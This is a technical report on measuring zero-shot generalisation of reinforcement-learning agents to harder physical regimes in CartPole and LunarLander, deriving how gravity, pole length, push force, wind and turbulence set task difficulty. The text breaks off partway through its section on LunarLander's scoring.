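# Zero-shot generalisation to harder physical regimes in reinforcement learning: how it is measured and where agents fail

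## What is tested, and the two benchmark tasks

In reinforcement learning, zero-shot generalisation is the ability of a trained agent to perform under conditions that its training never included. For example, a learning program pushes a simulated cart left and right to balance a pole hinged on top. It trains under Earth's gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, until it can keep the pole upright for as long as the simulator allows. The experimenter then switches learning off, doubles gravity to 19.6 and runs the program again from fresh starting positions. The program gets no practice at the new setting and no signal that anything has changed. The test measures how long the pole stays up.

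Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), which introduced the programming interface that many of these experiments use, describes a basic loop in which the agent takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward. Experience is divided into episodes, each of which starts from a randomly drawn state and runs until the environment reaches a terminal state.

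In this report, the state is a full description of the system at one moment. For the cart and pole, it consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network, and it is frozen when its parameters no longer change. A training step is one action and its result during learning, so a budget of a million steps means a million actions, regardless of the number of episodes. A regime is one setting of the physical constants, and the nominal regime is the one in which the agent trained.

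### Physics as a context

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Gravity, friction and mass all sit inside $P$. To describe a whole family of tasks that differ only in their physics, researchers add one more variable, the context $c$, and write

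$$P(s' \mid s, a, c)$$

where $c$ is a list of physical constants. The result is a contextual Markov decision process, or contextual MDP. Hallak and colleagues proposed it in 2015, and Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built their account of the field on it. Notation varies without much consequence. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, write $P^c(s' \mid s, a)$, while *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) has $p(s' \mid s, a, \theta)$.

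For the cart and pole, $c$ can be a vector of five numbers that determine the physics, as in the version of the task in MTEnv, a library of multi-task environments. Gravity is 9.8 plus five times the first number. The others shift the cart's mass, the pole's mass, the length setting and the force of a push. Setting all five to zero gives the default task, and (1.96, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives the doubled gravity of the opening example.

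The context changes only between episodes. A contextual MDP also allows the reward function to vary with $c$, but Benad and colleagues hold it fixed, as is common in studies that vary the physics, so that returns in two regimes at least measure the same things.

Whether the agent observes $c$ is a separate choice. Kirk and colleagues treat the context as a part of the state that can't change during an episode, so the problem is partially observed if the agent's observations leave it out. Even an agent without memory can have some information about a hidden constant, because its current state may depend on that constant. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) measures how much knowing $c$ would improve a prediction of the next state once the current state and action are known, which is $I(c; s' \mid s, a)$. In a grid world with a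 hidden wind, this quantity was 0.871 when averaged evenly over the interior of the grid, but only 0.077 at the states a randomly acting agent visited. The agent drifts downwind, so its position already reveals much about the wind. When the experimenters removed that information by moving the agent to a random cell every two steps, the figure rose to 0.723.

Smirnov and colleagues took those measurements in small synthetic environments with random actions, and trained no policies. The measurements do show that a single observation can contain evidence about the physics, but training under only one gravity doesn't reward a policy for learning to use that evidence.

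Whether one fixed policy could do well in both regimes, even in principle, depends on how the contexts differ. Benad and colleagues call a family of contexts overlapping if a single policy that ignores the context can perform well across all of it, and non-overlapping if every such policy without memory falls substantially short in at least one context. Reversed controls are non-overlapping, because the same push moves the cart left in one context and right in the other. They class continuous changes of mass or gravity as overlapping. If that is right, the lack of a gravity reading does not by itself explain why a policy drops the pole at 19.6. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Contextualize Me* that optimal behaviour across contexts requires information about the context. The two claims are compatible, because a policy can do well in every context without being optimal in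 each.

### What counts as zero-shot

Kirk and colleagues define the problem by what the experimenter may use and what the experimenter then measures. The learning algorithm gets a set number of interactions with the training contexts. The score is the expected return of the resulting policy in the test contexts:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_{\text{test}}}\left[R(\pi, c)\right]$$

with $R(\pi, c)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ in one episode under context $c$. No training in the test contexts is allowed, and neither is any data from them.

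This rules out fine-tuning, where the agent keeps learning for a while in the new regime, which Benjamins and colleagues call few-shot generalisation. It also rules out much of meta-reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn how to adapt quickly. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) distinguishes these settings by how many episodes the agent has to adjust to the test context. Transfer learning and meta-learning typically allow several, while a zero-shot agent has to cope within the first.

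Continual learning, in which an agent keeps training as its tasks change, is a different problem from zero-shot generalisation, but the two are compatible. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent that will keep learning after deployment must still be reasonably competent at the start to be deployed safely. *Before We Adapt* (2026) studies how much of what a continual learning agent has learned can be reused before it begins to adapt. Kirk and colleagues also argue that policies that never update are preferable where safety audits are expensive, because each update requires a new audit.

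A policy with memory still qualifies as zero-shot if it adapts only within the episode, since the definition above allows the policy to take the whole history of the current episode as input. For example, a recurrent network might detect early on that the pole is tipping faster than usual and push earlier from then on. Its internal memory changes while its parameters stay fixed. RL², a meta-learning method, carries memory from one episode to the next by design, so a zero-shot test has to clear that memory before each episode.

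Definitions of zero-shot evaluation differ on whether a method may change its own weights during a test episode. Hansen and colleagues built a method in 2021 that does this, using a training signal that needs no reward. Kirk and colleagues count it as zero-shot because the adaptation happens within one episode. Benad and colleagues allow no gradient updates during evaluation, so their protocol would exclude it. Both rules are defensible, but scores under one should not be compared directly with scores under the other.

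"Zero-shot RL" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for agents that face new reward functions while the transition function stays the same. Jeen illustrates the difference with a smart thermostat trained to hold a house at 22°C. Holding the same house at 18°C is a new task with the same physics, while holding an office building at 22°C is the same task with new physics.

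Being able to adapt to new reward functions does not make an agent able to adapt to new dynamics. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin and Zisman (2025) examined the forward-backward representation, a method that learns where different policies lead, so it can produce a policy for a new reward function without further training. It could not produce reasonable policies when the dynamics changed. Di Ventura and colleagues also forbid planning at test time, whereas in tests of new physics an agent may plan without limit, using a model it learned beforehand.

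Di Ventura and colleagues regard it as a grey area when an agent holds many policies and searches among them once it learns the new reward function, because the search takes more computation as the number of policies grows. This concern mostly doesn't apply to physics tests, where the usual way to choose among stored policies is to try them out. Someone who runs each of ten saved policies for an episode at doubled gravity and reports the best has changed no parameters, but has broken the one-episode rule by using ten episodes of data from the test regime to decide which policy to report. This differs from switching within an episode, as in the agent Seo and colleagues built in 2020, which holds several learned models of the dynamics and plans with whichever has best predicted the transitions so far.

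### Interpolation and extrapolation

A test regime can lie inside the range of physical constants covered in training (interpolation) or outside it (extrapolation). With two constants there is an intermediate case, where each constant is within its training range but the combination is new. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity at 1, and gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction at 1, but never varies both together.

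| Test regime (friction, gravity) | Relation to training |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) and (1, 1) | Interpolation: training covered these combinations |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) | Combinatorial interpolation: each value is familiar, the pair is new |
| (0.2, 0.5) and (1.1, 1.5) | Extrapolation: at least one value lies outside its training range |

Kirk and colleagues also define the middle category, combinatorial interpolation, as the convex hull of the training contexts, meaning every point that lies between training points. In this example the hull is a triangle that contains only regimes where friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. Their own two examples fall outside it, with sums of 1.0 and 1.4. Researchers who report combinatorial interpolation should therefore specify which definition they are using.

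Interpolation and extrapolation are easier to tell apart when only one constant varies. Jeen trained agents with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, then tested them at 1.0 times (interpolation) and 2.0 times (extrapolation).

An agent trained only in the nominal regime has a training range of one point, so every other regime is extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues call this a strong form of the test and doubt that standard methods can pass it, because they see no reason to expect a policy to handle unseen values. They found that benchmarks with a single training context mostly changed what the agent sees, not the physics. Of the 55 environments in their catalogue, 19 varied the dynamics, and only one of those varied the dynamics alone. Domain randomisation, which redraws the physical constants during training, widens the training range and so turns some extrapolation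 into interpolation.

Whether a regime outside the training range is harder depends on the task. For an agent trained at a gravity of 9.8, values of 5 and 14.6 are equally far from training, but a pole falls more slowly at 5.

### CartPole and LunarLander

Both tasks are part of Gymnasium, which the Farama Foundation maintains as the successor to OpenAI Gym. CartPole is based on a control problem that Barto, Sutton and Anderson described in 1983. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, the agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. All four values start at random between −0.05 and 0.05. At each step, the agent must push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Every step, including the last, earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from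 the centre, or after 500 steps.

The return therefore equals the number of steps survived and cannot exceed 500. The official threshold for the current version, CartPole-v1, is 475. The older CartPole-v0 stopped at 200 steps and had a threshold of 195, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. An optional setting restores the original reward scheme, which gives 0 for each step and −1 for the fall, so its scores are on a third scale.

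In LunarLander, the agent lands a rocket in two dimensions. Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page lists eight observations: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, angular velocity, and whether each of the two legs is touching the ground. The four actions are to do nothing or to fire the left, main or right engine. The craft starts at the top centre of the screen with a random push, and the landing pad is always at the origin. By default, gravity is −10 and there is no wind. An experimenter can change gravity, wind power and turbulence power when creating the environment. CartPole has no documented arguments for changing its physics, so the experimenter edits the constant in the environment or uses a library such as MTEnv or CARL, which Benjamins and colleagues built.

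At each step, the lander's reward rises as the craft gets closer to the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Firing a side engine subtracts 0.03 points per frame, and firing the main engine subtracts 0.3. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. The episode ends when the body of the craft hits the ground, when the craft drifts off the side of the screen, or when it comes to rest. The standard time limit is 1,000 steps. Unlike CartPole's return, the lander's can be well below zero.

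"Solved" is loosely defined for LunarLander. The Farama Foundation counts a single episode as a solution if it scores at least 200. OpenAI's *Leaderboard*, a wiki that anyone could edit, set a much stricter standard, an average of 200 over 100 consecutive trials. For CartPole-v0, it required an average of 195 over the same number of trials. Users there reported needing anywhere from 16 to 499,474 episodes to solve LunarLander-v2, so knowing that an agent solved the task tells us little about how much training it had. All of these thresholds apply to the default physics, and there is no official passing score for variants such as CartPole at doubled gravity.

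Five learning algorithms account for most of the agents in the comparisons that follow.

- DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the future return of each available action with a neural network, learns from a store of past transitions, and picks the action with the highest estimate.
- A2C (advantage actor-critic) adjusts the policy directly, making an action more likely when it turned out better than a second network, the critic, had predicted.
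- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also adjusts the policy directly, but limits how far any one update can move it.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a randomised policy from stored experience and adds a bonus for keeping its actions varied.
- TD-MPC2 learns a model of how the environment responds and, at every step, plans a short sequence of actions inside that model.

A frozen TD-MPC2 agent still plans, but with a model learned under the old gravity. SAC and TD-MPC2 in their usual forms produce continuous actions, such as a throttle level, which suits the continuous version of LunarLander but not standard CartPole. DQN needs a short list of discrete actions. The algorithms also differ in how much experience they need. According to Jeen, methods that learn action values, like DQN, need about a tenth as much experience as methods that learn only a policy. The same number of training steps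 can therefore be enough to train one agent fully but far too few for another.

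## How CartPole's physics sets its difficulty

Gymnasium moves the cart and pole with two short formulas, simple enough that an experimenter can predict much of what a new gravity or pole length will do before training any agent. Let $\theta$ be the pole's angle from vertical in radians, $F$ the force of the push (10 to the right, −10 to the left), $m$ the pole's mass (0.1), $M$ the mass of cart and pole together (1.1), $g$ gravity (9.8) and $l$ half the pole's length (0.5). The code computes the pole's angular acceleration as

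$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g\sin\theta - \cos\theta\,\dfrac{F + m l\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta}{M}}{l\left(\dfrac{4}{3} - \dfrac{m\cos^2\theta}{M}\right)}$$

and the cart's acceleration as

$$\ddot x = \frac{F + m l\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta}{M} - \frac{m l\,\ddot\theta\cos\theta}{M}$$

It then moves everything forward by 0.02 seconds, which is one control step.

In Gymnasium's CartPole code, "length" is half the pole's length. In appliedAI Institute's *Source code for training_classical_control.inverted_pendulum*, a variant of the same task, it is the full length and defaults to 1.0. Setting it to 1.0 therefore gives the ordinary pole in appliedAI's code but a pole twice as long in Gymnasium. The lengths below use Gymnasium's definition.

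### How fast the pole falls

An episode ends at 12 degrees, so the pole never leans far while the agent is in control. At such angles $\sin\theta$ is close to $\theta$, $\cos\theta$ is close to 1, and the term with $\dot\theta^2$ is negligible. The first formula shrinks to

$$\ddot\theta \approx \frac{g\theta - F/M}{l\,(4/3 - m/M)}$$

With no push, the pole's lean feeds on itself and soon grows exponentially, at the rate

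$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{g}{l\,(4/3 - m/M)}}$$

For the default task, $4/3 - 0.1/1.1$ is 1.242, half of that is 0.621, and the square root of 9.8/0.621 is 3.97 per second. The time constant $1/\lambda$, in which the lean grows by a factor of about 2.7, is 0.252 seconds, or 12.6 control steps. (The simulator's crude way of stepping through time adds about half a step.)

Doubling gravity shortens the time constant to 8.9 steps, and so does halving the pole's length, because gravity and length affect it only through the ratio $g/l$. Doubling the length increases it to 17.8 steps. If nothing pushes the cart and the pole starts at rest with a lean of 0.05 radians, the largest starting angle, the pole passes 12 degrees after 28 steps in the default task, 20 at doubled gravity and 39 at doubled length.

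### Is a longer pole harder?

By this measure a longer pole is easier to balance, just as a broom is easier to balance on a fingertip than a pencil. But Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention "a very light and long pole" in passing as an example of a more difficult CartPole, without giving a calculation.

The pole's mass barely affects how fast it falls until the pole weighs about as much as the cart. Cutting the mass from 0.1 to 0.01 lengthens the time constant only from 12.6 to 13.0 steps. In the most extreme settings that Packer and colleagues tested, the half-length runs from 0.05 to 1.0 and the pole's mass from 0.01 to 1.0. Across that range, the time constant goes from 3.3 steps for the shortest, heaviest pole to 18.4 steps for the longest, lightest one, which falls slowest.

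Their remark still has some merit, because the rate of fall doesn't account for the push. One push changes the pole's angular velocity by 0.29 radians per second in the default task, and by only 0.15 with a pole twice as long, so a correction takes more steps. But gravity's turning effect on the longer pole is weaker by the same factor. The push is therefore as strong as before relative to the fall it has to stop, and the pole's angle follows the same course more slowly.

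The track, however, stays the same length when the pole gets longer. Combining the two formulas gives $\tfrac{4}{3}\,l\,\ddot\theta \approx g\theta - \ddot x$, so the distance the cart must travel to correct a given lean is proportional to the pole's length. Bringing the pole upright from 12 degrees at rest takes at least 0.14 units of travel with the default pole and 0.28 with the doubled one. The cart has 2.4 units on each side of the centre, so even the doubled pole needs only a small fraction of the track. With a half-length of 5, the minimum would be 1.4 units, and the length of the track could well determine whether the agent succeeds.

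So a pole of twice the default length is easier to balance, but a frozen policy may still do badly with it, because the policy learned how much a push turns the default pole and how far the cart drifts meanwhile, and both have changed. AutoML's *CARL*, the home page of the CARL library, suggests a popular kind of test, which is to train a policy on short CartPole poles and see whether it transfers to longer ones. This is a fair test of transfer, but over most of the range the test task is slower than the training task.

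### What a push can hold

The rate of fall says how soon the agent must act. Whether its action is strong enough is a separate matter. Setting the angular acceleration and angular velocity to zero in the full formula gives the angle at which a steady push exactly balances gravity:

$$\tan\theta^* = \frac{F}{Mg}, \qquad \text{or for small angles} \qquad \theta^* \approx \frac{F}{Mg}$$

In the default task, a constant push balances the pole at a lean of 43 degrees, far outside the 12-degree limit. A push can therefore right a momentarily still pole from any permitted angle. The push can't continue for long, because the cart keeps accelerating and would run off the track in about 0.7 seconds from the centre.

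Stronger gravity lowers $\theta^*$, while a change of length leaves it alone. Doubled gravity and a halved pole thus have the same time constant and are still different tasks:

| Regime | Time constant (steps) | Effect of one push on angular velocity (rad/s) | Angle a push can hold | Track on each side, in half-lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 12.6 | 0.29 | 43° | 4.8 |
| Half the length | 8.9 | 0.59 | 43° | 9.6 |
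| Twice the gravity | 8.9 | 0.29 | 25° | 4.8 |
| Twice the length | 17.8 | 0.15 | 43° | 2.4 |
| Twice the length and gravity | 12.6 | 0.15 | 25° | 2.4 |

The last row is relevant to a guess by Benjamins and colleagues. When they varied gravity and pole length together, agents without access to the context did much better than with the other pairings, and they suspected that the two effects cancel out. In CartPole, the effects cancel in the rate of fall but not in the strength of the push. The result may not be from CartPole, though. The text presents it as a variation on CartPole, while the caption names Pendulum, a task in which the agent turns the pole directly. The ratio $g/l$ also appears in Pendulum's equation, so the guess is reasonable for either task.

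### Harder, different and impossible regimes

A frozen policy's score can drop for several reasons. The new regime may be harder, leaving even the best policy less room for error. It may be different but no harder, so that a policy trained there would do as well as ever, while the old one fails because its responses have the wrong size or timing. Or it may be impossible for any policy to reach the original score in the new regime. Benjamins and colleagues note that changing the context can lower the best attainable return, in extreme cases until the task has no solution.

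Doubling gravity makes CartPole harder because the pole falls faster and the largest lean the push can hold is smaller. Halving the pole's length also makes the task harder, but only because the pole falls faster and each push changes its angle more. Doubling the length mostly makes the task different rather than harder.

CartPole remains possible when gravity exceeds about 43 metres per second squared, the value at which $\theta^*$ falls to 12 degrees. Episodes start within 0.05 radians (less than 3 degrees) of upright, and a good policy never has to let the pole get near 12 degrees. Above this gravity, though, some leans within the permitted range are unrecoverable, so if the pole reaches one, the episode continues for a few steps after the agent has lost any chance of saving it.

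The real limit has to take the pole's motion into account. Define $z = \theta + \dot\theta/\lambda$, the angle plus the angular velocity times the time constant. The linearised equation then gives

$$\dot z = \lambda\left(z - \frac{F}{Mg}\right)$$

A push to the right shrinks a positive $z$ only while $z$ is below $F/(Mg)$. Above that value, no sequence of pushes can recover the pole. The worst start has an angle and an angular velocity of 0.05 each, in the same direction, and its $z$ exceeds $F/(Mg)$ only when gravity passes about 171. At lower gravity, the linearised model does not rule out recovery from any start. A gravity of 43 is better understood as the point above which the strength of the push, rather than the 12-degree rule, limits recovery.

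Researchers often choose their ranges more roughly. Packer and colleagues set theirs by hand so that a policy trained on the default would struggle in the moderate settings and fail in the extreme ones. This guarantees a visible drop in performance, but the drop doesn't show whether a regime is harder or just different, because the ranges were chosen by how the default policy behaves. Benjamins and colleagues kept to magnitudes at which the environment was "still solvable", by which they meant returns better than outright failure. In CartPole, a regime could meet this standard even if no policy could reach a return of 500.

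### The score ceiling

CartPole's return also has an upper limit, which can hide changes in how well a policy balances the pole. Episodes are capped at 500 steps, or 10 seconds of simulated time. A policy might keep the pole within 2 degrees of vertical under default gravity but let it swing out to 10 degrees under doubled gravity. It would score 500 in both regimes, so the measured loss would be zero, even though most of its margin would be gone and slightly stronger gravity might make it fail every time.

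A shorter cap on episode length misses more of the failures that develop slowly. Packer and colleagues ran CartPole for at most 200 steps and counted an episode as a success if the pole stayed up for at least 195, or about 4 seconds. A policy that balances the pole perfectly but lets the cart drift at 0.4 units per second would reach the edge of the track at around step 300, so it would pass their test but fail to finish the 500-step version.

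They preferred a success rate to the average return partly because rewards can change with the physics, as when a heavier torso increases a walking robot's energy penalty. This advantage matters little in CartPole, which gives a reward of 1 per step under any physics, and the success rate doesn't distinguish an episode of 20 steps from one of 194.

An experimenter can easily distinguish between policies that reach the maximum score of 500. One way is to raise the time limit. Another is to record the pole's largest lean and the cart's farthest position in each episode, since these can differ even when the scores are equal. Increasing gravity until each policy fails also works, because two policies that both score 500 at 19.6 m/s² may fail at very different values.

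### Push force, time step and sensor noise

AutoML's *CARL Classic Control Environments* lists six CartPole constants that a user can vary: gravity, pole length, cart mass, pole mass, push force (from 1 to 100) and the time between control steps (from 0.002 to 0.2 seconds).

A weaker push doesn't change how fast the pole falls, but it lowers the largest angle at which a push can hold the pole. Halving the force to 5 lowers this hold angle to 25 degrees, as doubling gravity does, but keeps the time constant at its default of 12.6 steps. Comparing those two regimes would separate the effect of a weak push from that of a fast fall. The hold angle drops to 12 degrees at a force of about 2.3. In the extreme settings of Packer and colleagues, the weaker of the two force intervals runs from 1 to 5, so nearly a third of it lies below that point. A stronger push mostly makes the task different, because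 the agent can hold the pole at larger angles but can't make small corrections.

In MTEnv, the fifth number in the context vector multiplies the default force of 10, so 0.2 gives a force of 2 and 0.1 a force of 1. Exactly zero, however, restores the default, so a sweep that includes zero could give misleading results. A negative value reverses the controls.

The time step determines how often the agent can act. At 0.04 seconds, the default pole has a time constant of 6.3 control steps, half the usual number. This has the same effect on the angle as cutting the pole to a quarter of its length, except that the angular-velocity readings are on a different scale. At 0.2 seconds, the top of CARL's range, the task is impossible because the first push gives the pole so much speed that it passes 12 degrees on the second step, whichever way the agent pushes and wherever the episode starts, so the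 return is always 2. From an upright start at rest, this happens at time steps of about 0.12 seconds or more.

Benjamins and colleagues varied the time step and the pole length together, using C51, a relative of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of returns. Long time steps combined with extreme pole lengths were hardest. Agents without context information generally did well at short time steps. The linearised equation explains the difficulty with short poles, which fall within a few control steps. It does not predict difficulty with long poles, so the more likely cause there is the limited track or what the policy had learned.

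Short time steps seem easier partly because of how CartPole is scored. The agent earns one point per step, so a pole that falls after the same simulated time earns about twice as many points with 0.01-second steps as with the default 0.02-second steps. The 500-step cap also covers only 5 seconds instead of 10. Scores at different time steps are comparable only if the experimenter fixes the maximum episode length in seconds and rescales the return to match.

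Sensor noise changes what the agent observes but not the transition function. Standard CartPole has none. The quantity $z$ can help judge how much noise is too much. In the default task, an error of 0.05 radians per second in the angular velocity matters as much as an error of 0.7 degrees in the angle. An angular velocity error of 0.3 radians per second would be as large as the effect of a whole push. A policy without memory can't average its readings over several steps, and a faster regime leaves less time for averaging even with memory. Noise can also be added to the action, as in MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.cart_pole*, where the default noise setting is 10 and the maximum force is 50. Action noise changes the transition function, so it counts as a change to the physics.

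### Constants that go stale

Experimenters often change CartPole's physics by creating the environment and then overwriting its attributes. For some constants, this gives the wrong physics without an error message. The code computes the total mass and the product of the pole's mass and half-length only once, when it builds the environment, and reuses these values at every step. Overwriting a mass or the pole's length doesn't update them. Both the ordinary and vectorised versions work this way in the copy posted on GitHub by jeremybk21 (2023).

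| Attribute overwritten after construction | Result |
|---|---|
| Gravity, push force, time step | Correct: the code reads them afresh at every step |
| Pole length | The pole falls at the right rate, but its recoil on the cart is wrong |
| Pole mass | The equations mix the new mass with the old total |
| Cart mass | Nothing changes at all |

Changing the pole's length causes only a small error. With a doubled pole near upright, the cart accelerates about 3.4% too slowly under a push. Changing the pole's mass causes a serious one. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 should bring the total mass to 1.5, but the stored total remains 1.1. A push then gives the pole 55% too much angular acceleration, and the time constant is 10.6 steps instead of 11.3. If the pole's mass goes above 1.47, the denominator of the first formula turns negative near upright, and gravity starts to pull the pole back up.

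The cart's mass is the most deceptive case, because the step function never reads it. Sweeping it this way leaves the dynamics unchanged, so every policy appears to generalise perfectly.

The fix is to recompute both stored values, which takes two lines of code. MTEnv does this whenever it changes the physics. The variant from appliedAI Institute takes the masses and length as arguments when it builds the environment and calculates the other values from them. A quick check is to put the pole in a known state, apply one push and compare the resulting velocities with those calculated from the formulas.

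### A five-step ladder

Gravity is the best single constant for a CartPole ladder. It can't go stale, and raising it makes the pole fall faster and the push weaker relative to gravity, so difficulty never moves in two directions at once. These five steps keep the hold angle above 12 degrees throughout:

| Step | Gravity (m/s²) | Time constant (control steps) | Angle a push can hold | Half-length with the same time constant at 9.8 |
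|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nominal) | 9.8 | 12.6 | 43° | 0.500 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 10.3 | 32° | 0.333 |
| 3 | 19.6 | 8.9 | 25° | 0.250 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 7.3 | 17° | 0.167 |
| 5 | 39.2 | 6.3 | 13° | 0.125 |

Everything else stays at its default, including the push, the time step, the starting states and the rules for ending an episode. The last column lists shorter poles, each with the same time constant as the gravity setting in its row. To use them, the experimenter must recompute the stored values. If a frozen policy balances the short pole but fails under the matching gravity, the fast fall alone can't explain the failure, and the first thing to suspect is that the push has less control over the pole.

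Doubling the pole's length is a useful extra test alongside the gravity ladder. The longer pole falls more slowly, so a policy that fails on it has probably learned responses that fit only the default pole. The formulas give no reason to think that 500 steps is out of reach even at the top of the ladder, but they assume a policy that always picks the right push. Training a reference agent at that gravity from the start would test whether a learning algorithm can find such a policy.

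## How gravity, wind and turbulence set LunarLander's difficulty

Experimenters can increase gravity much further in CartPole than in LunarLander. The Farama Foundation's documentation gives 0 and −12 as the bounds for LunarLander, so they can strengthen the default gravity of −10 by less than 20%. The source file for version 2 of the environment, *lunar_lander.py*, rejects any value that isn't strictly between the bounds, so −12 itself is not allowed, but a value such as −11.99 is.

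Wind and turbulence are less restricted than gravity, because values outside their recommended ranges only trigger a warning. Those ranges are 0 to 20 for wind power and 0 to 2 for turbulence power. Wind power sets the strength of a sideways force on the craft's centre of mass, and turbulence power sets the strength of a torque, which turns the craft without pushing it in any direction.

One switch turns on both wind and turbulence, with a default wind power of 15 and turbulence power of 1.5. Setting the wind power to 20 with the switch off has no effect, so every policy appears to generalise perfectly, as with CartPole's cart mass.

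### How much thrust the engine has to spare

The constants in the source are enough to estimate how hard each regime is before training anything. Multiplying the areas of the craft's body and legs by their densities gives a total mass of about 4.96. One step of the main engine delivers an average impulse of 13 × 4/30, or 1.73, and there are 50 steps in a second. At full thrust, the upward acceleration is therefore

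$$a = \frac{50 \times 1.73}{4.96} \approx 17.5 \text{ units per second squared}$$

on average, although any single firing can be as weak as half this or as strong as one and a half times.

Gravity cancels 10 of those 17.5 units, which leaves 7.5 for braking. At a gravity of −12, only 5.5 remain. That 20% increase in gravity cuts the available braking by 27%, and the craft needs 37% more distance to stop from the same speed. Doubling gravity, which CartPole tolerates easily, would make LunarLander impossible. Even starting from rest with the engine firing all the way down, the craft would hit the ground at about 7 units per second. The CARL library allows a wider range of gravity than Gymnasium does, so its users need to keep the 17.5 limit in mind.

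Stronger gravity also leaves the agent less time to steer. In the discrete version of the task, the agent can fire only one engine per step. To hover, it must fire the main engine on 57% of steps at the default gravity and on 69% at −12, so the share left for the side engines drops from 43% to 31%.

At a wind power of 15, the wind's force peaks at about 14.5, while a side engine firing on every step averages 12. The side engines can't hold the craft in place by themselves, so it has to lean into the wind and use the main engine to push sideways as well as up. To hover against a sideways force $F$, a craft of mass $m$ must lean at an angle $\varphi$ given by $\tan\varphi = F/(mg)$.

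| Regime | Braking left at full thrust (units/s²) | Steps on which the main engine fires in a hover | Lean needed at the wind's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, no wind | 7.5 | 57% | 0° |
| Gravity −12 | 5.5 | 69% | 0° |
| Wind power 5 | 7.4 | 57% | 6° |
| Wind power 15 | 7.2 | 60% | 16° |
| Wind power 20 | 7.0 | 61% | 21° |
| Gravity −12, wind power 20 | 5.0 | 72% | 18° |

Stronger gravity leaves less spare thrust, while wind takes very little thrust but forces the craft to fly at an angle. The simple hand-written controller that comes with the environment never aims for a lean of more than 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees), so the lean needed at a wind power of 20 is close to the most its designers thought sensible. The combined regime needs less lean than wind alone because the main engine is already working harder against gravity, so a smaller tilt gives the same sideways push.

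Turbulence is weaker relative to the controls. At the default power of 1.5, its maximum torque is about a third of what a side engine produces. An agent can always correct the rotation, but doing so takes time steps.

### The wind over time

The strength of the wind at step $t$, as a fraction of the wind power, is

$$\tanh\big(\sin(2k(t+C)) + \sin(\pi k(t+C))\big), \qquad k = 0.01$$

where $C$ is a random offset between −9999 and 9999. Turbulence follows the same formula with an offset of its own, so the torque and the sideways force don't rise and fall together. The sum of the two sine waves never exceeds 2, and tanh(2) is 0.964, so the wind never quite reaches its nominal power.

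The first wave repeats every 2π/0.02 (about 314) steps and the second every 200. The ratio of these periods is π/2, which is irrational, so the combined pattern never repeats exactly. On average, the wind changes direction once every 100 steps, or two seconds.

Over shorter periods, the wind is nearly constant. When both waves peak together, it stays between 92% and 96% of its nominal power for 25 steps on either side of the peak, or one second in total. At a power of 15, that second of wind gives an uncorrected craft a sideways speed of 2.9 units per second and moves it 1.4 units, while the landing pad extends only 2 units on each side of its centre.

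This persistence makes the wind harder to handle than random jitter of the same size. Fifty independent pushes in random directions mostly cancel, typically leaving about a seventh of the speed that fifty equal pushes in one direction would. Before Gym added wind and turbulence settings in version 0.24, researchers had to write their own disturbances. In *Solving The Lunar Lander Problem under Uncertainty using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Gadgil, Xin and Xu drew a new random force at every step, and in some of their settings it averaged zero. Results from that kind of disturbance are weak evidence of how agents would handle Gym's current wind.

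None of the craft's eight observations measures the wind. The wind power and the offset count as context because they stay fixed for the whole episode, but the wind itself changes during the flight. A policy without memory has to react to the drift and rotation in its current observation.

In LunarLander's source code, wind and turbulence act only while neither leg is touching the ground, on or off the pad. Contact also pauses the wind's time counter, so if the craft bounces back into the air, the wind resumes where it left off. The hard part of a windy landing is therefore everything before the first touch, because the craft can then settle in still air.

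### What a perfect landing scores

Even a perfect pilot would score differently under different physics, but by less than the list of penalties suggests. At each step, the code computes a quantity that rates the craft's current situation:

$$\Phi = -100\sqrt{x^2+y^2} - 100\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2} - 100\,|\theta| + 10\,(\text{legs on the ground})$$

The position, the velocity and the angle $\theta$ are in the units of the observations. The agent's reward is the change in $\Phi$ since the previous step, minus the cost of fuel. When these changes are added up over an episode, everything in the middle cancels. If the episode ends with a landing or a crash at step $T$, the return is

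$$\Phi_{T-1} - \Phi_0 - 0.3\,N_{\text{main}} - 0.03\,N_{\text{side}} \pm 100$$

where $N_{\text{main}}$ and $N_{\text{side}}$ count the steps on which each type of engine fired before the last one. The 100 points replace the final step's reward. The documentation used to call them an "additional" reward, and the Farama Foundation has since corrected this.

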